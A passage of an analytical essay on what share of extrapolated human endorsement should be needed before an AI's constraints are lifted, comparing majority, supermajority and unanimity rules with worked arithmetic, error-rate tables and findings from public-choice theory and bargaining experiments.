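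Rae also gives a reason to expect unanimity to fail in large groups. If a measure has a probability p of harming each of n people, and the risks are independent, the chance that it harms nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent risk to each of 1,000 people, that is about one in 23,000. The same group would almost certainly meet a 95 per cent rule, because only about ten people would have a reason to object. For an even chance that nobody among eight billion people is harmed, the risk to each would have to be roughly one in 11.5 billion. Extrapolated people who knew the same facts would probably agree more often than independent risks imply, but a risk that small leaves little room for exceptions.

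### The case for one half

Rae had already given the two kinds of loss equal weight in a 1969 article on constitutional choice. He imagined a person who wants to avoid seeing a proposal she supports fail or one she opposes pass. He concluded that simple majority rule minimizes the number of these disappointments she can expect. Taylor (1969), in *Critique and comment*, proved that it is the only rule that does so.

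Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 support a proposal. Blocking it disappoints 60 people, and passing it disappoints 40. If the group splits evenly, either decision disappoints 50. Siding with the majority, when there is one, disappoints the fewest people, so someone who might be anyone in the group is least likely to be disappointed under majority rule. Later work still compares rules from the position of someone who doesn't yet know her preferences. Schmitz and Troeger credit Rae with pioneering this method and extend it to a wider set of rules.

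The result depends on the assumptions that the person has no reason to think she is more likely than others to be in the minority, and that reaching a decision takes no time or effort. It also assumes that the two disappointments count equally, and that everyone's disappointment counts equally. These last two assumptions are doubtful for a ban on new minds, since a delayed release and a catastrophic one are very different disappointments.

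McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, defends majority rule on another ground, arguing that it protects the worst-off minority more than any other rule because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. This is a good reason to use a low threshold only when people can reverse the release, since the losers could not overturn an irreversible one.

### When one side has more to lose

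The assumption of equal stakes is easy to drop. Suppose that an unwanted release costs each objector L, and that an unwanted retention costs each endorser R. Let s be the share of people who endorse the release. If the AI lifts the constraint, the average loss per person is (1 − s)L. If it keeps the constraint, the average loss is sR. Lifting the constraint does less harm when sR is greater than (1 − s)L, which gives

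s > L/(L + R).

This formula is elementary arithmetic about expected losses, and Buchanan and Tullock do not state it. When L and R are equal, the threshold is one half, which agrees with Rae and Taylor. When an unwanted release is twice as bad as an unwanted retention, the threshold is two thirds. The formula also gives the ratio of losses that would justify a given threshold. A 90 per cent rule is right if L is 9 times R, and a 95 per cent rule if L is 19 times R.

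A designer who sets 95 per cent for every constraint therefore assumes that wrongly releasing the AI from a constraint is always 19 times as bad for an objector as wrongly keeping the constraint is for an endorser. That ratio may well be too low for a ban on creating trillions of minds, and it is surely too high for a limit on electricity, because people could restore the limit the following week if they disliked the result.

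No finite ratio of losses justifies unanimity under the formula, because L/(L + R) equals 1 only if keeping the constraint harms nobody or the harm to an objector is infinite. In a group of fixed size, the requirement is a little less extreme. Among 100 people, a single objector should prevail over 99 endorsers if she stands to lose more than 99 times as much as each of them does. Among eight billion people, the ratio is nearly eight billion, and it rises with each person added to the electorate even though the objector's own loss stays the same.

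In the earlier example of 93 endorsers and 4 objectors, release is the less harmful choice unless L is more than about 23 times R, the same figure we got from Yudkowsky's weighing of strong feelings. A fixed threshold relies on a single guess about that ratio. An AI that could estimate the stakes in each case would not need the guess, but people would then have to trust its estimate of how much everybody cares as well as its count of who agrees.

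Ordinary elections may reveal strength of feeling without anyone having to estimate it. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* studies large elections where voting is voluntary and takes some effort. If 90 per cent of people prefer one option and the other 10 per cent care at least nine times as much, the 10 per cent turn out at a rate at least nine times as high and win. The paper finds that majority rule is the only supermajority rule that gives the result with the greatest total benefit under these conditions. A poll of extrapolated volitions has no turnout, so a designer can't rely on this effect to protect people who care intensely.

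The cost curves can also include both stakes. If every level of support, from nobody to everybody, is equally likely, a threshold of x gives an expected loss of L(1 − x)²/2 from unwanted releases and Rx²/2 from unwanted retentions. Setting L to 200 gives the external cost used in the table, 100(1 − x)². If R is 50, an endorser has a quarter as much at stake as an objector, and the retention cost is 25x². Adding this to the other two costs lowers the best threshold from about 80 to about 71 per cent.

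If the decision cost is then set to zero, the best threshold is exactly 80 per cent, as L/(L + R) predicts. Buchanan and Tullock's model, which has no retention cost, would give 100 per cent. Their view that unanimity is best when agreement is costless therefore assumes that costless bargaining can satisfy every objector. This matters a good deal for an AI that estimates agreement without asking anyone to bargain.

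### Can anything but consent show an improvement?

Buchanan and Tullock disagreed with critics who would add up gains and losses in this way. They argued that an economist's belief that a change would benefit everybody is only a hypothesis, which general agreement supports and refusal counts against. Nobody can directly observe the value of L for an objector, so anyone who overrules her because the total favors the change is relying on a comparison he can't check.

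A contribution to Liberty Matters (2013), an online forum on political and economic ideas, similarly defends Buchanan against the charge of favouring the status quo. It argues that he started from existing arrangements because analysis has to start somewhere, and gave them no moral weight. In his 1998 foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, Robert Tollison answers early reviewers who made the charge by pointing out that the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting. This is evidence of the book's influence, but it doesn't help someone whose proposed change is vetoed.

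The contractarian reply is strong against an outside planner who claims to know what everybody's losses are worth, but weaker against a person choosing a rule in advance. Buchanan and Tullock allow her to compare what she would gain when she wins a vote with what she would lose when she is outvoted, because both amounts are hers. L and R can likewise be her own estimates. If she would rather risk one unwanted release than 30 unwanted retentions, she has a reason to accept a threshold below unanimity that doesn't require comparing her feelings with anyone else's.

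Consent also fails to justify keeping a constraint that most people reject. If 93 people want a release and 4 object, the release lacks unanimous consent, but so does the constraint. Another principle must determine which applies while people disagree. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* identifies such a principle underlying *The Calculus of Consent*. It argues that for everybody to have a veto, all acts must start out forbidden and become lawful only when nobody vetoes them. It contrasts this with the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay's view that all acts start out allowed. A designer who makes a constraint the default has chosen to have the AI's acts start out forbidden, and this justifies requiring unanimity for release only if the designer has a good reason for that choice.

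Anything less than unanimity has a different problem if consent is what counts. According to a Mises Institute essay, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard's best point against Buchanan and Tullock is that near-unanimity leaves somebody out. A person overridden under an 80 per cent rule has not agreed to anything. Rae, who has little sympathy for the consensual ideal, similarly observes that, judged purely by consent, a rule of all but one is no different in kind from majority rule or a dictatorship. Buchanan and Tullock can reply that the person consented to the rule. But no living person has agreed to a threshold that an AI's designers chose for her, so the designers would have to say that she would have agreed to it, which is again an estimate.

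The effect of a near-unanimity rule such as Wicksell's depends on the default. Rae notes that Wicksell wanted unanimous approval for continuing public spending as well as for increasing it, so a programme that lost its support would end. Under the same rule, an AI's constraints would lapse by default. Brennan stresses that Wicksell also assumed a just distribution of property before anyone received a veto. The designers' early guess about what an AI should never do has no comparable claim to be a just starting point. A high threshold for lifting a constraint therefore has to be justified by the stakes, and that justification is much stronger for constraints on irreversible acts, where L may be many times R, than for constraints that people could reinstate.

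## What happens to the two costs when the voters are extrapolated?

An AI that estimates what people would want doesn't have to hold meetings or win anyone over, so most of what Buchanan and Tullock called decision cost disappears. That cost was their reason for accepting less than unanimity, so their model now implies a threshold close to 100 per cent. Two other losses are reasons for a lower threshold. People remain bound by constraints that should have been removed, and the AI may be wrong about what they would want.

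### Cheap agreement

In the earlier illustration, a threshold of x had an external cost of 100(1 − x)² and a decision cost of 2/(1.02 − x), and their sum was lowest at about 80 per cent. If computing endorsement cuts the decision cost a hundredfold, to 0.02/(1.02 − x), the sum is lowest where 200(1 − x) = 0.02/(1.02 − x)², which gives x ≈ 0.966, or about 97 per cent.

Retention cost, by contrast, rises with x, because a stricter threshold keeps more constraints in force that people ought to have lifted. The simplest way to draw it is a straight line, 30x. Computing the votes does not reduce this cost, because the loss comes from living under the constraint. An AI could repeat the poll daily and lift a constraint as soon as support reached the threshold, but that helps only if support eventually reaches it. With retention cost included, the best threshold falls to about 85 per cent.

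| Share that must agree | Original two costs | Decision cost cut a hundredfold | Retention cost of 30x added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 16.8 | 11.17 | 31.2 |
| 80 per cent | 13.1 | 4.09 | 28.1 |
| 85 per cent | 14.0 | 2.37 | 27.9 |
| 90 per cent | 17.7 | 1.17 | 28.2 |
| 95 per cent | 28.8 | 0.54 | 29.0 |
| 97 per cent | 40.1 | 0.49 | 29.6 |
| Unanimity | 100.0 | 1.00 | 31.0 |

Under the original costs, unanimity cost more than seven times as much as the best rule. In the last column it costs only about 11 per cent more. Extrapolating the voters therefore removes most of the original case against unanimity, and the rest depends on the retention cost.

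The figure of 85 per cent comes almost entirely from the invented slope of 30. A slope of 10 would give about 94 per cent, and a slope of 60 about 70. The shape of the external cost matters even more. The curve 100(1 − x)² is nearly flat near unanimity, so moving from 99 per cent to unanimity reduces the external cost by only 0.01 units while adding 0.3 units of retention cost. If the external cost were a straight line, 100(1 − x), the same move would lower it by a whole unit, and unanimity would be the best rule even with the retention cost. With the original decision cost, the best threshold for the same straight line would have been about 85 per cent.

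So a designer cannot use the illustration to choose a number, but it does show that easier agreement raises the best threshold and that a rising retention cost lowers it. Whether the best threshold reaches 100 per cent depends on how much the last few objectors stand to lose. They probably lose little if the constraint is a limit on electricity use, but if it is a ban on creating new minds, they may be the people who would suffer most from a release, and then the straight line is closer to the truth.

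### Reading eight billion people without a mistake

An AI that guesses what people would endorse can guess wrong, so the new decision cost is the effort of avoiding mistakes. Like bargaining, avoiding mistakes gets far harder as the threshold nears 100 per cent. This calculation is short, but neither Yudkowsky nor Buchanan and Tullock made it.

Suppose that all 8.2 billion people alive would favour a release, and that the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading each of them as an objector, independently of the others. On average it will make 8.2 such mistakes. The chance that it makes none, and so reports unanimity, is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of 8.2 billion, which is very nearly e^(−8.2), or about one in 3,600. Rae's calculation about harm had the same form, but his objectors had a reason to object, whereas these are supporters the AI has misread.

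A 95 per cent rule would barely notice these errors.

| Threshold | Objections allowed among 8.2 billion | Misreading rate at which a release that everyone favours still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 820 million | just under 1 in 10 |
| 95 per cent | 410 million | just under 1 in 20 |
| 99 per cent | 82 million | just under 1 in 100 |
| 99.9 per cent | 8.2 million | just under 1 in 1,000 |
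| Unanimity | none | about 1 in 12 billion, for an even chance |

Errors matter to a supermajority rule when support is close to the threshold. If the AI misreads 2 per cent of supporters as objectors and 2 per cent of objectors as supporters, true support of 96 per cent looks like 94.2 per cent, and a 95 per cent rule wrongly keeps the constraint. A designer who knows the error rate can correct for this by lowering the pass mark to 93.2 per cent, which is what true support of 95 per cent would look like. The same correction does not work for unanimity, because a designer who decides that eight reported objectors are probably all mistakes, and releases the AI anyway, has switched to a very high supermajority.

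A better reply for a defender of unanimity is that the eight should be examined again. The AI could model each of them in more detail, or somebody could ask them. This would catch random errors, but it would not help where the AI misreads a person because it lacks some fact about her life. A more detailed model would probably repeat the mistake, and if asked, she would answer as her present self, not her extrapolated one. The number of people to re-examine also rises with the error rate, to 8,200 at one in a million and 8.2 million at one in a thousand.

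### Forecasting a crowd

A population is often easier to predict than a person. Yudkowsky thought that even if a ban on sentient simulations made individuals harder to predict, an AI might still predict some wishes of a whole planet with much greater statistical reliability. His example was a forecast of 78 to 82 per cent agreement, which he thought might be good enough for writing the successor procedure.

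Such a forecast can test for a supermajority if the threshold lies outside its range. A release that needs 75 per cent passes, and one that needs 85 per cent fails. A threshold of 80 per cent lies inside the range, so the AI would have to look more closely or leave the constraint alone. This kind of forecast cannot test for unanimity, because an equally precise one centred on 98 per cent would run from 96 to 100 per cent, a difference of 328 million people.

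The AI could apply a supermajority rule without modelling everybody. If true support is 97 per cent, the share in a random sample of 10,000 people will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of it, which is enough to show that support exceeds 95 per cent. A sample can't establish unanimity, because anyone outside it might object. Yudkowsky described his procedure as extrapolating "a population volition, not the volition of any one individual", and guessed that even very crude models of people might predict some parts of it. He drew no conclusion about thresholds from this, but a procedure of that kind suits a supermajority rule and could hardly be used to apply a unanimous one.

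Relying on forecasts also means that a designer has to choose not only a threshold of support, as in an election, but also how confident the AI must be that support has reached it. A designer might accept 90 per cent support at 99 per cent confidence for an ordinary constraint, and ask for 99.99 per cent confidence before an irreversible release. To be 99 per cent confident that nobody objects, the AI would have to put the chance that any given person objects at no more than about one in 800 billion, assuming those chances are independent.

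### Errors that people share

So far we have assumed that the AI's mistakes are independent, like separate coin tosses. But a single AI using a single method will probably make many of its mistakes together. If it wrongly concludes that artificial minds cannot suffer, it will give that false belief to everyone it extrapolates.

Independent errors almost entirely cancel out in a large electorate. If each estimate has variance σ², the average over n people has variance σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is approximately σ²/n + ρσ², and the second term stays the same however many people the AI consults. With a 5 per cent error rate and a correlation of 0.1, the reported share for eight billion people has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, roughly the same as for ten independent estimates.

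This is worse for a supermajority rule, because one mistake can produce many false endorsements. Imagine that 84 people out of 100 would truly endorse new minds and 16 would object, 12 of them because the minds might suffer and 4 because they think nobody has the right to create minds at all. The AI's mistake about suffering turns the 12 into endorsers, so the AI reports 96 per cent support. A 95 per cent rule would then lift the ban, but unanimity would keep it, because the mistake doesn't affect the other 4 people's reason for objecting. The more varied people's reasons are, the more likely somebody will still object when the AI is wrong. This protection fails if the error affects everyone, as it did in the earlier case of the extrapolated judge.

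Shared errors also weaken the arithmetical case against unanimity, because the figure of 0.03 per cent would be quite different if the same mistakes came in batches. An AI that misreads 8.2 million people at once, but only in one poll in a million, also has a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading any particular person, yet it would report unanimity correctly in all but one poll in a million. A designer therefore has a strong reason to avoid unanimity if they expect scattered errors, but some reason to stay near it if they fear a single large one. Checking the result with a second AI that uses a different method would address the large error more directly than raising the threshold from 95 to 98 per cent.

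### Would better-informed people agree more often?

Even a perfect AI could find unanimity only if the extrapolated people all agreed. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect them to agree more than living people do. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, some from poor reasoning, and others from impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out when people's wishes are combined, as with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other, while goodwill adds up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But he did not think agreement was certain. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about millions of later choices, so extrapolating her can widen the range of things she might want.

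*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, is much less hopeful. It grants that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. For example, two people may differ over euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalising it. But it regards present agreement as weak evidence of future agreement. People with very different values all want health and wealth now, because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will want different worlds. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

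Forethought adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set off from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. In the simplest model, each walker takes steps of equal length in random directions, and after n steps they are typically √(2n) steps apart, which is about 14 steps after 100 and about 141 after 10,000.

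The picture leaves out anything that might draw the walkers together, such as learning the same facts. Suppose that before each random step, both walkers cover a tenth of the distance to some common point. Their separation then levels off at about three steps, however long they walk. So Yudkowsky and Forethought disagree largely about whether reflection has such a pull, and how strong it is. Even with the pull, though, the walkers never meet. This matters for a threshold because a steady pull could bring 95 per cent of people to the same side of a question without bringing everyone there.

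The historical evidence is inconclusive. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that societies tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as they industrialise and then move beyond industry. This trend may reflect moral learning, a single wave of liberal ideas that could have gone differently, or values that happen to suit industrial economies. Only moral learning would give much reason to expect people to agree more after thinking for longer.

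Forethought also considers a more demanding kind of agreement than a release poll requires. It asks whether people would converge on what makes a future nearly as good as possible, and argues that small differences could lose most of the value. A release poll has one yes-or-no question, and people who want very different futures can all answer yes. Forethought's argument is therefore a strong reason not to expect unanimity on contested questions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a particular release could get 90 per cent support.

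Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that argument can remove disagreement at all. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they reject the view that disagreements are ultimately misunderstandings, and cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper in describing it. They hold that societies have ways of resolving conflicts, which let them work despite misalignment that "cannot be argued away". The citation is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who allowed that humankind might turn out to want nothing coherent. But if Leibo and colleagues are right, a threshold is one of those ways of resolving conflicts, and it has to work for people who will keep disagreeing.

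Material circumstances also affect agreement. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that two people who each want an apple may have an unavoidable quarrel if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. An AI with ample resources might find a version of a release that satisfies people who would have opposed it in a poorer world. It could not satisfy someone who thinks that creating minds is wrong wherever it happens.

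### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A unanimous result can mean less than it appears to. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group favours the bridge because they want the old way of life to disappear and expect an influx of goods and people to end it. The rest want to keep the old ways, and they favour the bridge because they expect only a little trade that will make life slightly easier. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people share a preference but not the reasons for it, and he argues that it gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge.

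The same thing could happen with new minds. Suppose half the voters want the minds to be servants and are 90 per cent sure they would remain servants. The other half want fellow citizens and are 90 per cent sure the minds would become equal citizens. If each side values the outcome it wants at +1, the other outcome at −1 and keeping the ban at 0, both expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from releasing the AI from the ban, so everyone supports it. Once they all learn what the minds would do, the half who wanted the other outcome change their vote to no.

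Here extrapolation makes agreement more meaningful. If everyone assigns the same probability p to servants, the first half expects 2p − 1 and the second half expects 1 − 2p. These can't both be above zero, so the false unanimity disappears whatever p is. But giving people the same evidence does not guarantee that they assign the same probabilities. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976), which Mongin refers to, shows that people must reach the same probability if they start from the same one and their conclusions are common knowledge. Extrapolated people might start from different ones. The AI could give everyone its own probabilities, but then everyone would share any mistake in them.

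The result also depends on whether people learn only more of what each could have found out individually, or everything that anyone knows. Mongin's example is an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 1 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without telling the other. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks it 99 per cent likely that hers is the only one, so she answers that an even number is improbable. If both give this answer, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is even and the answer they reasonably agreed on is wrong. An AI that extrapolated each of them separately could report their agreement, but one that let them share what they had seen would get the opposite answer. Yudkowsky's phrase about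 having "grown up farther together" suggests letting them share.

Shared knowledge does not remove every case of spurious unanimity. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Everyone supports it, but some want the traditional way of life to end and put up with the poor becoming more comfortable, while others have the opposite reasons. Mongin thinks this unanimity is spurious too, because anyone who endorses the bridge on the country's behalf has to side with one group's reasons against the other's.

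This case seems weaker, because nobody has made a mistake, nobody will be disappointed, and Buchanan and Tullock would say that each person's agreement is enough evidence. But we shouldn't read too much into a release, since people who lift a ban on new minds for opposite reasons will disagree about what to do next. That is another reason to ask about each large use separately.

Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. He suspects that spurious unanimity poses some difficulty for democratic decisions, but not enough to call democratic sovereignty into question, because the citizens have made the decision themselves. That defence doesn't apply to an extrapolated endorsement, because nobody has decided anything. A supermajority can be just as spurious as unanimity, and raising the threshold from 95 to 100 per cent doesn't fix that. An AI could help more by reporting people's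 reasons along with the totals.

### Which idealised person?

The result of a poll also depends on how the AI idealises people. Forethought lists some of the choices that most accounts of idealised wishes leave open: how a person would resolve contradictions among her wishes, how much weight her first intuitions should have against a simple theory, which arguments should count as persuasive, and how far from her present views she may go. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought argues, there is probably no objectively correct way to make these choices. Two careful designers could then extrapolate the same hundred people, and one could get 93 endorsements while the other gets 85.

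The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that a person cannot forever try to approximate who she would become in ideal conditions, and has to create herself actively, often here and now. On that view, some people may have no answer for the AI to discover. Forethought suspects that many people would see their idealised self as undesirably alien. They might not regard its endorsement as their own, and unanimous agreement among such selves would then do little to reassure them.

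A designer with several defensible methods may be tempted to try them until one gives the desired result. If each method independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting enough support, trying two raises the chance of at least one false pass to about 10 per cent, and trying twenty raises it to about 64 per cent. Yudkowsky allowed a small search that would vary how far to extrapolate and try two orders of evaluation. He wanted it to look only for coherence and to stop at a satisfactory answer, which a Last Judge would check. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

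The people running a release poll may want the release, which strengthens the temptation to choose an extrapolation method for its result. Requiring unanimity strengthens it further, because few methods would produce a unanimous result. One safeguard is to fix the method before anyone asks about a particular constraint. Another is to require the release to pass under every method on a short list, so that the result does not depend on one designer's preference. With this second safeguard, if 93 of the hundred people endorse the release under one method and 85 under another, a 90 per cent rule would keep the constraint and an 80 per cent rule would lift it.

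### People with no settled answer

In the earlier example of 93 endorsers, 4 objectors and 3 people with no determinate volition, a 95 per cent rule lifts the ban only if the AI leaves the 3 out of the count. How the AI should treat them depends on why they have no answer.

Some answers are a matter of chance. Yudkowsky thought a definite answer might not exist even in principle, because the underlying physics is random. If the AI finds that each of the 3 has a 30 per cent chance of endorsing the release, it can count each as 0.3 of an endorsement, for a total of 93.9. It can also calculate the chance that a full set of answers would reach the threshold. At 94 per cent, at least one of the 3 must endorse, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. At 95 per cent, at least two must, and the chance is about 22 per cent. Even if the 4 objectors changed their minds, unanimity would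 still need all 3 to endorse, and the chance of that is 2.7 per cent.

Other people contradict themselves. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It suggests asking which topping he would choose from all three at once, or what he would want after learning that his preferences are circular. If his answer varies wildly with how one explains this to him, the article instead suggests other ways of helping, such as letting him choose his own topping and making sure the pizza is not poisonous. Similarly, if a person's view of new minds changes with the wording of the explanation, the AI should not count him as an endorser, because it could pick the wording that produces an endorsement.

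People may also be torn because the two options are too different to compare. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, or say they are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A small improvement to one option would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent, but not for someone who is torn. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, examines the principle that a change is an improvement if it is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else. Many well-known writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". Hedden argues that when some options are on a par, this looser version implies a cycle in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first, so it must be false.

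He is writing about what is better for people, but a poll can produce the same kind of cycle. For example, three people might be polled on three versions of a constraint, A, B and C.

| Person | Prefers | Is torn about |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | B to A | C, compared with either |
| Ben | C to B | A, compared with either |
| Cleo | A to C | B, compared with either |

If the AI leaves out anyone who is torn, replacing A with B has unanimous support, because only Ana has a view. Replacing B with C then has unanimous support because only Ben has a view, and replacing C with A because only Cleo does. The AI could keep changing the constraint for ever, each time with 100 per cent agreement. If it counts torn people as refusals, each change has the support of one person in three, and none goes through.

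A designer can combine the two counts by requiring support from 95 per cent of those with a settled answer and 90 per cent of everyone. The 93 endorsers meet both conditions. The second condition also rules out any circle of fewer than ten changes, as long as nobody's own preferences run in a circle. No one can then endorse every step of a circle, so the average support over its k changes is at most (k − 1)/k, which is below 90 per cent when k is less than ten.

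If people without a settled answer count as refusals, their share of the electorate limits the support that any release can get. If 3 per cent of humankind, or 246 million people, have no settled answer, no release could meet a threshold above 97 per cent. Even one such person would make unanimity impossible. A designer who wants a workable unanimity rule would have to define unanimity as the absence of any objector, and would still need to require a minimum share of active endorsements to keep the AI from going in circles.

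## Can one holdout still extract a price?

Buchanan and Tullock accepted less than unanimity mainly because a unanimity rule lets one person refuse consent until the others pay her. An AI that reads people's real wishes would detect a bluff, but some ways of holding out don't depend on bluffing and could survive in a poll of extrapolated people.

### Ninety-nine people and one refusal

Suppose that lifting a constraint is worth 10 to each of 99 people and leaves the last person, Nora, worse off by 1. The 99 gain 990 in total, so the surplus is 989 after making up Nora's loss. Under unanimity, the constraint stays unless Nora agrees. Any payment to her between 1 and 990, split equally among the others, would leave everybody at least as well off as before, and the voting rule doesn't determine the amount. If Nora claims to need 500 and the others believe she won't accept less, they should pay,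 because each would contribute about 5.05 and still gain about 4.95.

The other 99 can also demand a price, since the group needs each person's consent as much as Nora's. If each of the 100 people demands a tenth of the surplus, their demands add up to ten times the surplus. Even an equal split, which many people would call fair, would pay Nora nearly eleven times her loss. The other 99 would each give her 0.11, for a total of 10.89, and everyone would end up 9.89 better off.

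Under a 95 per cent rule, a single holdout can no longer extract a price. The 99 can go ahead without Nora, and if one of them also holds out, the rest can go ahead without him. Six people would have to refuse together to block the release. But the lower threshold also removes Nora's fair compensation for her loss of 1.

A holdout withholds consent to get a better deal, and a sincere objector withholds it because the proposal harms her. Nora is a bit of both, since 1 of the 500 she wants covers a real loss and the other 499 is strategy. Someone who thinks it wrong to create new minds might sincerely turn down 500. The two look alike from outside, because a holdout can gain by copying the objector's arguments. But if Nora believed that an offer of 2 was final, she would take it, while the sincere objector would still refuse. In ordinary politics it is hard to make people believe an offer is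 final, because everybody knows the 99 would rather raise it than lose 990.

### Bargains that fail because people can lie

Buchanan and Tullock thought rational people would keep bargaining while there were gains to share, so they would eventually agree and unanimity would mainly waste time. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) were more pessimistic in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. They studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where only each person knows what a yes is worth to her, and that value may be negative. If these values are independent of one another, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes approaches zero as the group grows.

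An example, which is not theirs, shows why. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 from a release and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, and only she knows which. The average gain is 7 per person, so in a large group the release is almost certainly worthwhile. To win unanimous consent, an organiser must pay each loser at least 20. But a gainer who poses as a loser collects that 20 as well as her 10. Her only risk is that her false report makes the group give up on the release, and in a large group one report hardly affects that decision.

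Let q be the probability that the release goes ahead if a particular person reports a loss, and q + d the probability if she reports a gain. Payments to losers must average at least 20q. An honest gainer has to do as well as a lying one, so 10(q + d) plus her payment must be at least 10q + 20q, which means that her payment must be at least 20q − 10d. If no money comes from outside, the payments can't add up to more than zero:

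0.9(20q − 10d) + 0.1(20q) ≤ 0.

This simplifies to 20q ≤ 9d. If one person's report changes the chance of release by one percentage point, that chance is at most 0.45 per cent when she reports a loss and at most 1.45 per cent when she reports a gain. As the group grows, d shrinks towards zero, and so does q.

Under an 80 per cent rule, a large group would approve the same release almost every time, because nobody would have to compensate the losers to get their consent. One person in ten would then lose 20 and receive nothing.

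Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer, yet the probability of reaching it goes to zero because people can misreport what the decision is worth to them.

### Holding out for a few pence

Laboratory bargaining games test how much of this happens with real people and small sums. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity makes people bargain harder. The 48 subjects, all Oxford students, divided £20 in groups of three. Each member proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and then a computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal had failed, the money shrank by a tenth and the group tried again. A proposal needed two of the three votes to pass for half the students and all three for the rest.

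Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of that gap arises because three votes are harder to get than two. But Miller and Vanberg found that individuals were also tougher under unanimity. Offered about 30 per cent, the share that theory predicts they would only just accept, they refused 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. They accepted about 90 per cent of better offers under either rule. Nobody in the game could lose by agreeing, so the refusals came from people who wanted more or thought the split unfair.

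They gained very little by being tough. In the 22 cases where somebody's refusal under unanimity could have led to a new round, the average offer rose from 28 per cent to 32 per cent. But the sum being divided had shrunk by £2, from £20 to £18, so the offer rose by only 16p, from £5.60 to £5.76.

Unanimity did protect people from exclusion. In the last ten periods under majority rule, 78 per cent of proposals gave one member nothing, and the proposer usually kept nearly 60 per cent. Under unanimity almost every proposer kept between 31 and 40 per cent.

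*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), a follow-up with 101 students, added groups of seven and made delay more expensive by halving the money after each failure to agree.

| First-round proposals that passed | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, first experiment | 87 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Groups of three, follow-up | 88 per cent | 74 per cent |
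| Groups of seven, follow-up | 75 per cent | 67 per cent |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, but the gap between the rules didn't widen. It was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity to become relatively harder to reach as groups grow. But Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem concerns groups much larger than seven, so the follow-up does little to contradict it.

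The students in these games had no private information about what was at stake. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) analyses a game in which players do. A proposer tries to buy the votes of two responders, each of whom privately knows what she will receive if the talks fail. Under unanimity, a responder gains by seeming hard to please, so she has a reason to vote no in the first round and wait for a better offer. Under majority rule, refusing is riskier because the proposer can buy the other responder's vote and leave her out. When Piazolo and Vanberg ran an experiment with a game of this kind, they found strategic refusals under unanimity, and fewer agreements than under majority rule. Behaviour under majority rule fitted the theory less well.

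### When people can talk first

Most groups discuss a question before voting, and discussion seems to matter more than the voting rule. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two thirds and unanimity in groups whose members had shared or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, much as theory predicts. Free discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule.

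Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, found a similar effect in bargaining over money. Groups of five students at the University of California, Los Angeles divided 250 tokens under a unanimity rule and lost a fifth of the sum each time they failed to agree. Without communication, 44 per cent of the groups had delays, and they lost about 15 per cent of the tokens. With a chat window, fewer than 7 per cent had delays, and they kept 99 per cent of the tokens. The students mostly wrote to the whole group, and in those messages they argued for equality. More than 90 per cent of the divisions they agreed on were exactly equal.

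This is encouraging about delay but less so about how much a holdout can extract, because Nora got her 10.89 from an equal split of the surplus. It also gives a designer another reason to let extrapolated people confer.

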